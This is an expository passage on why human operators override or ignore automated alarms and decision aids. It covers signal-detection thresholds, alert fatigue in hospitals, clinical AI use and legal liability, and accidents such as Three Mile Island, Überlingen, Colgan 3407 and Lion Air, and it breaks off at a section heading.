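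That average covers large differences between types of alert. About 98 per cent of overrides were appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts and 96.5 per cent for allergy alerts, but only 2 per cent were appropriate for alerts that recommended a different drug because of the patient's poor kidney function. A hospital that tried to lower its overall override rate could easily pressure doctors to accept useless duplicate warnings, while the overrides that matter are in a much smaller category.

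### Redesigning the alarm

**Setting the threshold.** Every alarm needs a rule for how strong the evidence must be before it sounds. In signal detection theory, the best rule is to sound when the evidence favours danger by more than:

[(1 − base rate) / base rate] × (N / M)

The pump monitor sounds whenever the evidence favours failure at all, or by more than 1 to 1. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a needless shutdown at £1,000 and a preventable failure at £50,000, it should wait until the evidence favours failure by about 20 to 1. If the evidence follows the usual bell curves, the change has these effects:

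| | Threshold 1 to 1 | Threshold 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 1 | 5 |
| False alarms | 999 | 149 |
| Alarms that are real | 9% | 39% |
| Total loss if operators shut down every flagged pump | £1.05 million | £0.38 million |

The higher threshold misses more failures but is much cheaper overall, even before allowing for operators who would have ignored an alarm that is real only 9 per cent of the time. But if operators check each alarm for £50 instead of shutting the pump down, a false alarm costs only £50, and the formula gives a threshold of about 1 to 1, which the monitor already has. Designers therefore need to know how operators will respond to an alarm before setting its threshold.

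**Stating the likelihood.** The monitor could also use both thresholds and label alarms "probable" above 20 to 1 and "possible" below it. It would give about 244 probable alarms, 39 per cent of them real, and 854 possible ones, 0.4 per cent of them real. Operators could respond quickly to the probable alarms and leave the possible ones for a routine check.

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students radar images with advice from an aid that gave its confidence level that a target was present. With clear images, people reported a target in about 18 of 24 cases when that level was 75 per cent, 13 when it was 50 per cent and 8 when it was 25 per cent. Targets were present in 18, 12 and 6 of those cases, respectively.

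In Spain and Bliss's study, people were more willing to report a target when the aid was more confident, which was mostly a sensible use of the information. Their own false-alarm rate rose from 26 per cent at low confidence to 63 per cent at high confidence, which Spain and Bliss treat as a drawback. But only 6 of the 24 high-confidence images had no target, compared with 18 of the 24 low-confidence images, so people made about four false reports at high confidence and five at low confidence.

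Stating the probability of an event can also make people less likely to disregard a warning about it. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting aid. People followed the advice less when there were more false alarms, but slightly reducing false alarms made little difference. Adding the probability of freezing made people follow the advice more and make better decisions.

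Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two hospitals that used the same drug information, only one of which graded its drug-interaction alerts by severity. Doctors accepted 29 per cent of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that graded them and 10 per cent at the other. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100 and 34 per cent, but the graded system did not let doctors proceed with those drug combinations, so they had to accept every one of these alerts. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

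*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. Patients who trigger many reminders may also be the ones for whom reminders are least useful, so removing some might help less than this figure suggests. The duplicate-drug alerts in Nanji and colleagues' hospital would be good candidates for removal, because doctors were nearly always right to override them. An alert that doctors often override wrongly, like the one about kidney function, needs a clearer explanation or a better display. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) likewise recommended changing how alerts appear to controllers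 as well as the algorithms that produce them.

Operators can learn from experience how often an alarm is right if they find out which alarms were real. Students in a study by Manzey and colleagues estimated this quite accurately after 100 practice trials with feedback. US forecasters, however, have no regular way of telling the public that a tornado warning was false. Publishing an alarm's record helps most when people think the alarm is less reliable than it is. If only 9 per cent of alarms are real, publishing the figure may lead more operators to ignore them, unless it appears beside the consequences of a missed failure. Separate figures for each type of alarm would also help keep operators from distrusting a reliable type because another is often false.

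### How false alarms appear in response records

If false alarms are causing operators to ignore warnings, operators should respond least to the types of alarm that are least often real. An investigator can compare response rates across alarm types, or before and after a change in the alarm threshold. The investigator should make the comparison separately for each operator, as with usage records after a failure.

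Slower responses can be an earlier sign of under-reliance than unanswered alarms. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), people responded quickly when most warnings were real and slowly when few were. When the proportion of real warnings was in between, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, so an average would have described neither. These delays were close to the best strategy for the experiment's rewards and penalties, so a slow response isn't necessarily a mistake.

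Operators who respond slowly but mostly to real alarms are probably checking them first, as the students in Dixon and colleagues' study did, and would benefit from a faster way to check. Those who respond to real and false alarms at the same low rate are probably not looking at the evidence.

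## Reasons for overriding other than distrust

Operators sometimes leave automation unused for reasons other than distrust. Some refuse it even though they believe it performs better than they do. Others never think of using it, or find that it takes more effort than it saves.

### Recognition, appraisal and intent errors

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes three errors that lead people to use automation too little or too much. In a recognition error, the operator does not notice that both automated and manual options are available. In an appraisal error, the operator misjudges how well one or both would work. In an intent error, called an "action error" in the chapter, the operator knowingly takes the option with the worse expected result.

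Suppose three inspectors examine weld radiographs by eye, although software on the same computer would find more of the cracks. The first doesn't know the software is there. The second believes it misses more cracks than they do. The third accepts that it finds more, but keeps working by eye because they enjoy it. The usage records look the same for all three, because none of them ever opened the software.

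Telling the second inspector from the third requires asking each whether they think they or the software would make fewer errors. Asking before they choose is best, since people may adjust their estimates afterwards to justify the choice. An inspector who wrongly says they would make fewer errors has made an appraisal error, while one who says the software would but still works by eye has made an intent error.

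Even after people have seen the scores, researchers still have to ask them whether they expect the aid to do better. In the camouflage experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, some students rejected an aid they had just seen outperform them. These students may not have believed that the aid would also do better on the next ten trials, so their choice is not clearly an intent error.

An intent error is an error only when judged by performance on the task. The third inspector may think a more satisfying day is worth the missed cracks, but the pipeline's owner would probably disagree.

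### Competition, duty and control

Psychologists call people's tendency to compete with a machine instead of using it the "John Henry effect", after the railway worker in American folklore who raced a steam drill, won, and died of the effort. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) predicted that the effect would be stronger in people with a personal stake in doing the task unaided.

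Researchers told operators how many errors they and an automated device had made. One group could then rely either on their own performance or on the device. The other group had to choose between the device and another person, so they had less of a personal stake. People who could rely on themselves were less likely to choose the device, whether it was the better or the worse option.

This suggests that people have a general preference for themselves. If a personal stake had only made them compare the scores more carefully, they should have made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

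It is harder to show that rivalry caused the preference. Some people may have expected their own performance to improve but not a stranger's, which would make their refusals appraisal errors. Others may have felt that they ought to do their own work, without wanting to beat anyone.

The reasons students gave in the research by Dzindolet's group support this last explanation for some people. Of the students who had a machine aid, 17 per cent cited a duty to rely on themselves, compared with 44 per cent of those who had a human aid. If the sense of duty came from competing with machines, it should have been more common among students with a machine aid. It may be closer to the ordinary feeling that one shouldn't freeload on a classmate's work, which people apply less strongly to a machine. The students gave these reasons after choosing, so they may not be the real reasons for their choices.

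The evidence that people override automation because they want control is less direct. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which Victor Riley found that students favoured manual operation even when it was clearly not the best strategy. The students may have liked being in control, but they may also have overestimated their skill. Zuboff's bank analyst, who objected to letting a computer do the thinking, is a clearer example.

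Researchers can test whether operators override an aid because they want control by giving them a version that makes the same recommendations but lets them carry out the final step. If operators use this version more, while their estimates of its accuracy and their own stay the same, wanting control was probably one reason they overrode the original.

Rewards may not be enough to overcome these motives. In *The Impact of S1 Versus S2 Thinking on Automation Usage Decisions*, Cornelius (2015) gave some participants in a simulated combat task advice from a machine that never made an error. They made fewer errors than participants without the advice, but earning zero, three or six credit points for correct decisions made no significant difference. Six points is a modest incentive in a student experiment, so larger rewards might still work.

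### When an aid takes more effort than it saves

People may be right not to use an aid that works well, because using it can take more effort than it saves. *Modeling Strategic Behavior in Human-Automation Interaction* (Kirlik, 1991) gives the example of working out 28 × 34. Nobody writes a program to do this once, even though a computer can multiply much faster than a person.

Kirlik analysed an experiment in which young men flew a simulated scout helicopter for 30 minutes at a time, looking for cargo and enemy craft. They also commanded four other helicopters by typing instructions. Without the autopilot, the scout coasted to a stop whenever its pilot turned to the keyboard. The designers expected anyone working alone to switch the autopilot on before typing and off afterwards. They expected pilots to switch it off because its top speed was 75 per cent of the top manual speed and it used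 more fuel.

None of the five people who worked alone did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time and one hardly ever. The other two alternated, but were no more likely to use it while typing than at other times.

The autopilot took 5 to 10 seconds to engage, while most typing sessions lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. Some of the typing was urgent, and a delay could mean losing a helicopter for the rest of the mission. Kirlik built a mathematical model to find the best strategy under these conditions. In the model, the pilot is in one of four states, flying by hand or on autopilot, with or without something to type. In each state, the pilot chooses between manual and automatic control.

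The autopilot earns 1 unit per second and flying by hand earns M. Kirlik assumed an average of 40 seconds between typing sessions, 10 seconds for each session and 1 second to disengage the autopilot. If it takes E seconds to engage, and each second of delay to the typing costs P units, the long-run earnings per second are:

- **Always using the autopilot:** 1
- **Always flying by hand:** 40M / 50
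- **Using the autopilot only while typing:** (40M + 10 − P × E) / (51 + E)

If a pilot earns 40 per cent more by hand than the autopilot does, M is 1.4. Always flying by hand then earns the pilot 1.12 units per second, even though the helicopter stands still while the pilot types. The table gives the earnings from the strategy the designers expected.

| Cost of delaying the typing | Autopilot takes 1 second to engage | Autopilot takes 8 seconds to engage |
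|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 1.12 |
| 5 units per second | 1.17 | 0.44 |

If the autopilot takes 8 seconds to engage, which is roughly the actual average, the designers' strategy is at best no better than ignoring the autopilot, and much worse if the typing is urgent. Someone who looked only at the typing sessions would see a stationary helicopter with an unused autopilot and might call this disuse.

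The model could also explain why one person would fly by hand and another would leave the autopilot on, because flying by hand throughout is better than constant autopilot only for pilots who earn at least 25 per cent more than the autopilot does. The two pilots who switched back and forth may have taken over for precise manoeuvres, because the map cursor was too coarse to direct the autopilot to an exact spot.

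Kirlik could not measure the penalty for delay precisely, so the analysis shows only that the pilots may have been acting sensibly. Designers can still use it to check whether automation takes too long to engage before they blame operators for not using it. Cutting the time it takes to engage the autopilot from 8 seconds to 1 would make the intended strategy worthwhile, even if the autopilot flew no better.

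Effort may also explain why doctors in a 2026 hospital trial used an AI system less as the trial went on. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the four-week trial of SHAKED, which uses several large language models to advise emergency doctors. The trial covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units, only one of which had the system. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use fell from 68 to 30 per cent.

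The odds that a doctor would open the system fell by 28 per cent with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 60 per cent chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29 per cent chance after four hours and a 10 per cent chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but hours on shift do not measure tiredness. Later in a shift, doctors may also have had more patients waiting, or have already consulted the system about the patients they still had. Fatigue within a shift does not readily explain why use fell over four weeks, since doctors started new shifts every week. Some of that fall may have been due to fading novelty.

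The doctors may not have lost much by not using the system. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, and consultations were not detectably faster. Even an appropriate output may be no better than what the doctor would have decided alone. The odds of using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so doctors seem to have chosen when it was worth opening.

Sometimes the extra effort comes from colleagues. In *Barriers and Opportunities Regarding Implementation of a Machine Learning-Based Acute Heart Failure*, a study of emergency staff's views on a tool that assesses heart-failure risk, 90 per cent of the staff said they used some form of decision support at least once or twice a week. But they were less likely to use a tool for admission decisions if the admitting team didn't follow the same approach. A tool's recommendation to send a patient home is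 of little use to a doctor if the admitting team uses another tool and disagrees.

### Liability for disagreeing with AI

A doctor who overrides an AI system may have to defend the decision in court. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how jurors might react, in a study that NEJM AI published in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how more than 1,300 members of the public considered two hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what they told people about the AI. The results for the brain bleed were:

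| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and how often its "all clear" results are wrong | About 33% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the chest case, 78.7 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the lung cancer that the radiologist missed, again more than when the AI had missed it too. Participants were also less likely to find against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI if they knew its error rate. Bernstein suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right when they don't know its error rate.

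These results imply that an AI system can make a radiologist's missed bleeds easier or harder to defend in court, depending on how many of them it flags. If it flags a share q of them, an average of 72.9q + 50(1 − q) per cent of jurors side with the patient. This exceeds the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI when q is above about a quarter. The calculation leaves out the bleeds that the radiologist catches because of the AI, which would not lead to such lawsuits.

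Liability gives doctors a reason to follow the AI when it flags something, because only wrong overrides lead to lawsuits over a missed condition. Suppose a radiologist rejects 300 flags and is right about 295. The other five patients could each bring a case in which the AI's flag counts against the radiologist. Ordering another scan for all 300 would remove most of that risk with little downside for the radiologist. Bernstein calls this overcorrection "defensive medicine" and warns that it raises costs and makes patients anxious.

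Scanning all 300 may still be the right policy for patients. By the rule for deciding when to act on an alarm, it is worthwhile if missing a bleed does more than 59 times as much harm as an unnecessary scan. But a radiologist who fears a lawsuit may order the scans whether or not the harm is that large.

Liability can also discourage doctors from following AI. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. A doctor who accepts bad advice can't count on the vendor to take the blame, and may feel safer with a decision they can personally explain. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

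Doctors may overestimate this second risk. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an experiment in which 2,000 US adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give standard or nonstandard care. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to depart from standard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think.

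Another way to limit the legal risk is to leave no record of a disagreement. In the interviews for *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, emergency doctors wanted a diagnostic aid to draw on the patient's record but insisted on keeping its output out of that record. Whatever their reasons, leaving the output out would make it harder to find out whether doctors override the aid too often.

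How a radiologist uses the AI also matters to jurors. Bernstein and other researchers gave nearly 300 mock jurors another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that about 75 per cent found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 per cent for reading it twice, first without the AI. Reading the scan alone first is safer in court, but it may lead to more overrides. It also takes time, which emergency doctors at the end of a shift may not have.

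All these figures come from people judging hypothetical cases, and few real cases have set precedents. The figures are better evidence of whether liability encourages doctors to follow or override a system than of how often a doctor would lose a lawsuit.

### Good reasons to do without automation

Operators may override automation to maintain their manual skill. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to replace them, yet still expect them to take over in abnormal conditions. An operator who never runs the process by hand will be poorly prepared to do so. Practicing by hand means worse performance when the automation would have done better, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the operator will need the skill.

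Suppose an operator works one shift in 20 by hand to stay in practice, which costs £200 in lost output each time. If the operator fails to take over successfully when the automation breaks down, the cost is £50,000, and practice reduces the chance of that from 30 to 10 per cent. With one breakdown in 200 shifts, practice costs £2,000 and saves £10,000 on average. With one in 2,000 shifts, practice costs £20,000 and still saves only £10,000, so a simulator might be a better way to keep up the skill.

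Doctors also worry that using AI could weaken their skills. Shahar Shelly, who developed SHAKED at Rambam hospital in Israel, warned that doctors could lose the ability to think without help (Shahaf, 2026, *בני אדם טועים יותר*). Shelly proposed that such systems leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. *קודם תפענחו לבד, ואז תפנו ל-AI* (Hadar, 2026) reports a new instruction to doctors to interpret findings alone before turning to AI. It also reports warnings that trainees could lose their skills and that doctors could become a rubber stamp.

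Operators sometimes override a system to test it. Someone who has just taken charge of a controller may switch it off for an hour to compare its output with their own. This can be worth a small loss if it prevents months of relying on the worse of the two. Testing a decision aid seldom requires an override, because the operator can write down an answer before seeing the advice and then follow whichever has the better record. If the supposed tests never end, or nobody records the results, the operator probably has another reason for overriding.

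**Professional duty.** A radiologist who signs a report is responsible for having examined the scan. This duty is a good reason not to copy the AI's answer without reading the scan, but it doesn't justify preferring one's own answer when the two disagree. A radiologist can meet the duty by reading the scan independently, considering why the AI disagrees, and then accepting that the AI is more likely to be right.

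A doctor may override a decision aid because it does not weigh the patient's values. The aid may correctly predict that an operation gives the patient the best chance of living another five years, and recommend it. If the patient would rather avoid months of recovery, the doctor should reject the recommendation. Counting this override as harmful because patients live longer with the operation judges the doctor by a goal that the patient does not share.

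An operator could also use such values as an excuse to reject any unwelcome advice. A sincere objection is easier to distinguish from an excuse if the operator names the value in advance and also applies it when it counts against their own preference. A doctor who cites the burden of recovery when the aid recommends surgery, but never when they favour surgery themselves, probably has some other reason for disagreeing.

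## Accidents in which people overrode working safety systems

In three accidents, people overrode a safety system that was working correctly. Investigators could reconstruct what the instruments showed and what the operators did, sometimes to the second. Distrust of the automation explains little of what happened in any of the three.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pressure rose in the cooling system of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979).

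About two minutes into the accident, two emergency pumps automatically began adding 1,000 gallons of water a minute. According to Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the cooling system under pressure, and took this to mean that the system had plenty of water. They were afraid of "going solid", or filling the system completely and losing the cushion of steam that absorbs changes in pressure. They therefore cut the flow from the pumps to less than 100 gallons a minute.

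The reactor was losing water. As the pressure dropped, water in the cooling system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser. The control room displayed both pressure and temperature, but nothing showed directly that together these readings meant the water was boiling. The operators also believed that the relief valve had closed, but the light they relied on showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. Over 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones.

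Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods and was severely damaged. The President's Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had not cut back the pumps. It expected the released radiation to have a negligible effect on people's physical health, but put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

The operators thought the pumps were supplying water that the plant didn't need. They apparently did not doubt that the pumps worked, so greater confidence in the pumps would not have changed their decision. If anything, they relied too much on the light and the level reading.

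The operators at Three Mile Island had been trained to keep the pressuriser at a specified level, and the plant's training simulator could not reproduce the conditions they faced. Operators at another plant, Davis-Besse, had made the same mistake in September 1977, but they avoided serious consequences because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and the leak was closed off after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors warned colleagues that the same error could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged them to send operators clear instructions. Nobody had done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened thirteen months after the warning.

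When two crews at different plants make the same mistake, the likely cause is something they share, such as their instruments or training. The Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on, but it rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board both planes died. The German air accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the collision in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

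Both aircraft carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate how soon each will be at its closest. At cruising altitude, it gives a spoken warning, "traffic, traffic", about 48 seconds before that point. If the danger remains at 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb or descend.

The two units coordinate by radio, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Each unit calculates its instruction for pilots who respond within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. If both crews comply, the aircraft move apart vertically at 50 feet a second.

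The two aircraft were at about 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend.

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS traffic warning | TCAS traffic warning |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | TCAS command to climb, as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS command to descend, which the pilot obeys |
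| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | Still descending | TCAS command to descend faster, which the pilot obeys |
| 13 | Still descending | Crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear |
| 8 | TCAS command to climb faster | Still descending |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

When the Tupolev's TCAS commanded a climb, a copilot with no duties on that flight pointed it out. The pilot in command replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot asked whether they should descend, but the controller's second instruction interrupted the discussion. The controller also told them the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left.

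The Boeing's crew descended as TCAS instructed. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 700 feet below it, by a rough calculation from the recorded data. But the Tupolev also descended, which cancelled out the separation the Boeing was creating. The Tupolev even got slightly below the Boeing, so the Boeing's faster descent brought the two closer together. Following TCAS can therefore be dangerous when the other crew doesn't, especially if that crew does the opposite of what TCAS commands.

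TCAS could reverse its commands when a crew went the wrong way, but only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending almost level with each other, so TCAS did not reverse its commands. Specialists at EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the encounter and found that the original commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. A modification that engineers had developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would also have prevented the collision if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it.

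The Tupolev's crew had been following the Boeing on their TCAS display for over a minute, and one of them had read out that it was at their own altitude, so they evidently trusted the system's information. The recording can't show whether the pilot in command privately distrusted its commands, but there are other reasons he might have followed the controller instead.

Choosing a person's instruction over a machine's resembles algorithm aversion, but the crew's flight manual gave some support for that choice. It described air traffic control instructions, together with keeping a lookout, as the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS as an additional aid. But the manual also prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The pilots had not practised responding to TCAS in a simulator, and their airline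 said they had never received a TCAS command in flight. They had also begun to descend just before the command came, so obeying it would have meant reversing the manoeuvre.

The BFU listed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules about TCAS among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing of the control centre. The controller was working alone at two workstations, without the usual visual conflict alert. TCAS did not send its commands to the ground automatically, so he could not see that he was contradicting one. IATA, the airlines' trade association, now advises pilots to follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

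### How often pilots follow TCAS commands

Twenty years after Überlingen, pilots still often failed to follow TCAS commands correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) studied pilots' responses using radar recordings from the core of European airspace. Their summary, *What's Going On Up There?*, covers nine million flight hours. Pilots followed 38 per cent of the commands, and in 58 per cent of cases they did not follow the command or flew in the opposite direction. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federation of air traffic controllers (IFATCA) puts the share of opposite responses at 34 per cent.

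Suppose two crews respond independently of each other. If each followed its commands 38 per cent of the time, both would comply in only about 14 per cent of encounters. If each went the wrong way 34 per cent of the time, at least one would do so in about 56 per cent.

Some of the failures were only slow responses. Results were much better 12 seconds after the command, although pilots were still flying almost a third of commands incorrectly. But FlightGlobal reports that compliance with plain "climb" and "descend" commands never exceeded 30 per cent, however long the command lasted. About half of pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, which can mean a weak response or none. The overall rate also depends on the counting method, since Airbus cites a EUROCONTROL finding that pilots fail to follow "more than 40%" of commands correctly.

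Pilots report far fewer failures. EUROCONTROL and IATA surveyed 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, who said they had not followed 15 per cent of the commands and had responded in the opposite direction to 6 per cent (EUROCONTROL, *TCAS RA Not Followed*). The radar study is the better measure of how often pilots comply, because pilots may not realise that their response was too slow or too weak. However, it did not examine their reasons, so the evidence on those comes from the survey.

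The most common reason, given in 45 per cent of the cases, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft. A pilot who can see that another aircraft will pass well clear may have good grounds for ignoring the command. But the BFU warns that pilots at high altitude at night can hardly judge another aircraft's distance or relative height. The Tupolev's crew had apparently seen the Boeing almost a minute before the collision. The two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots, so the Boeing would have looked small until the last few seconds.

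Gaps in training may also contribute. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots train only about 30 per cent of the time for less common commands, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude. About 5 per cent of pilots who had not followed a command reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, so a complete lack of recent training can't explain most cases, though poor training might explain more.

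Pilots who ignore a TCAS command usually avoid an accident. Fortune (2015) describes an earlier EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights, in which about 25 per cent of pilots failed to take the correct action after a warning. None of these incidents led to an accident. TCAS has to warn pilots before a collision is certain, so many of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. Pilots therefore have little opportunity to learn from their mistakes.

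The benefit of complying is clearer over many flights. In *TCAS RA not followed*, Blajev and Drozdowski estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, and would reduce it further if pilots complied better. IATA planned to add compliance measures to the data it shares with airlines in 2025, which could help them see whether their own pilots have improved.

Michalski and Drozdowski found that every day some aircraft fly with TCAS out of service or in a mode that gives only traffic warnings, so their crews would get no command telling them how to avoid a collision.

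### Colgan Air 3407

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air flight 3407, a turboprop airliner, was approaching Buffalo, New York, on autopilot. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, the crew lowered the landing gear and reduced thrust to slow down, but the speed kept falling. An aircraft that gets too slow may stall, meaning its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

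According to FlightGlobal, the aircraft had two systems to protect against a stall. A stick shaker vibrates the control column as a warning. If the aircraft continues towards a stall, a stick pusher pushes the column forward to lower the nose, though pilots can overpower it.

When the shaker activated, the autopilot disconnected at 131 knots, and the captain pulled the column back. Albright (2015) notes that the aircraft was still about 20 knots above its stalling speed. The shaker had activated earlier than usual because the crew had set a switch for icy conditions. Pulling back then caused an avoidable stall. The pusher activated three times, and the captain pulled against it each time. Plane & Pilot reports that the first officer also raised the flaps, which reduced the wings' lift. The aircraft crashed into a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

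The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report on the crash, *Loss of Control on Approach*, in 2010. *Colgan Findings* (2022) contains the NTSB's conclusions. The captain should have responded to the shaker automatically, but his actions were "consistent with startle and confusion". Neither pilot thought of the icing switch when the shaker activated, and the captain did not recognise that the pusher's activation was a proper step in recovering from the stall.

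The investigators concluded that pulling against the pusher made the stall worse and prevented a potential recovery. That finding is less definite than the one about Three Mile Island, that the emergency pumps would have prevented the core damage. At Buffalo, the clearer mistake came before the pusher activated, when the captain could still have prevented the stall by lowering the nose.

The captain may have felt the pusher and distrusted it, but the NTSB's findings suggest that he didn't understand what was happening, and he had only seconds to work it out. Airline pilots at the time practised recovering as an aircraft approached a stall, and instructors expected them to lose as little altitude as possible. This training may have encouraged them to keep the nose up, and gave them little experience of the pusher. The captain had also failed several tests during his training. He would probably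 have benefited more from practice with the pusher than from evidence of its reliability.

### An override that saved the aircraft

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew also felt the stick shaker, and an automatic system lowered the nose of their Boeing 737 MAX, but this time the automation was wrong. They were flying from Denpasar to Jakarta in Indonesia. Engineers had just replaced a sensor that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, but the shaker still activated at take-off and continued for the whole flight, according to Australian Aviation's *Indonesia releases preliminary report on Lion Air crash* (2018).

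The captain saw a warning that the airspeed readings disagreed, handed control to the copilot and compared the main displays with the standby instruments. The comparison showed that the captain's display was unreliable, so the copilot kept flying. The aircraft's automatic trim, which adjusts the tail to raise or lower the nose, pushed the nose down three times. Aviation Safety Network reports that the crew then moved the trim switch to "cut out" in response. They flew the rest of the way with manual trim and landed safely.

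The next day, the same aircraft crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off with another crew, killing all 189 people on board. Fortune (2018) reports that the two crews faced the same set of failures. BusinessLIVE's *Doomed Lion Air jet was not airworthy on penultimate flight, says report* (2018) describes how the captain on the second flight kept trying to raise the nose while the automation pushed it down. The captain was right to resist the automation, which the earlier crew had switched off, but pulling on the controls did not stop it from lowering the nose again.

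The captains of the Colgan aircraft and the second Lion Air flight both pulled against automation that was lowering the nose. The Lion Air captain was right to do so and the Colgan captain was wrong, because only the Lion Air system was acting on false readings. A rule that pilots must never resist such a system would have helped at Buffalo, but could have led to a crash on the first Lion Air flight, to Jakarta. The crew of that flight had better grounds for their override than a general suspicion of automation, since they had compared the instruments and seen the trim move the wrong way three times.

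This override is famous only because the aircraft crashed the next day. Investigators seldom examine a flight that lands safely, so accident reports are a poor guide to how often overrides are mistakes. Suppose people override safety systems 1,000 times and are right 900 times. If one in ten of the 100 mistaken overrides causes an accident, there will be ten accident reports, and perhaps none about the 900 overrides that were right. The other 90 mistakes may also go unrecorded. Estimating how often people override wrongly requires records of ordinary operations, such as the radar data on TCAS.

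Even a successful override can leave the next crew in danger. Indonesian investigators said the first Lion Air crew should not have continued to Jakarta, because the aircraft was not airworthy with its stick shaker constantly active. The crew reported problems after landing, and an engineer worked on the disagreements in the speed and altitude readings. The fault was still there when maintenance staff cleared the aircraft to fly the next morning.

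## What overrides cost in business, courts and medicine

The record of an override rarely shows what would have happened if the operator had followed the recommendation. Researchers have to estimate that outcome to measure how much overrides worsen results over thousands of ordinary decisions.

### Estimating the missing outcome

The most reliable way to measure the effect of overrides is to carry out some and ignore others at random. The two groups of cases are then alike on average, so any difference in results beyond chance comes from the overrides. But few hospitals or courts would agree to ignore a doctor or judge at random, and the findings apply only to the system and people studied.

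Researchers can also compare decision-makers whose cases are assigned by chance. If a rota decides which judge hears each case, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those detained by strict judges would have behaved. They have to extrapolate to defendants whom every judge would detain, because none of them are released. The method is much weaker when cases aren't assigned by chance, because differences in results may then come from differences in the cases.

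The easiest method is to compare the override with the original recommendation. A company that keeps both the computer's sales forecast and the manager's adjusted version can check later which was closer to actual sales. This works only if the company can observe the outcome whichever version it uses. It also gives the wrong answer if the manager was trying to do something other than predict sales.

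### Merchants and a stocking system

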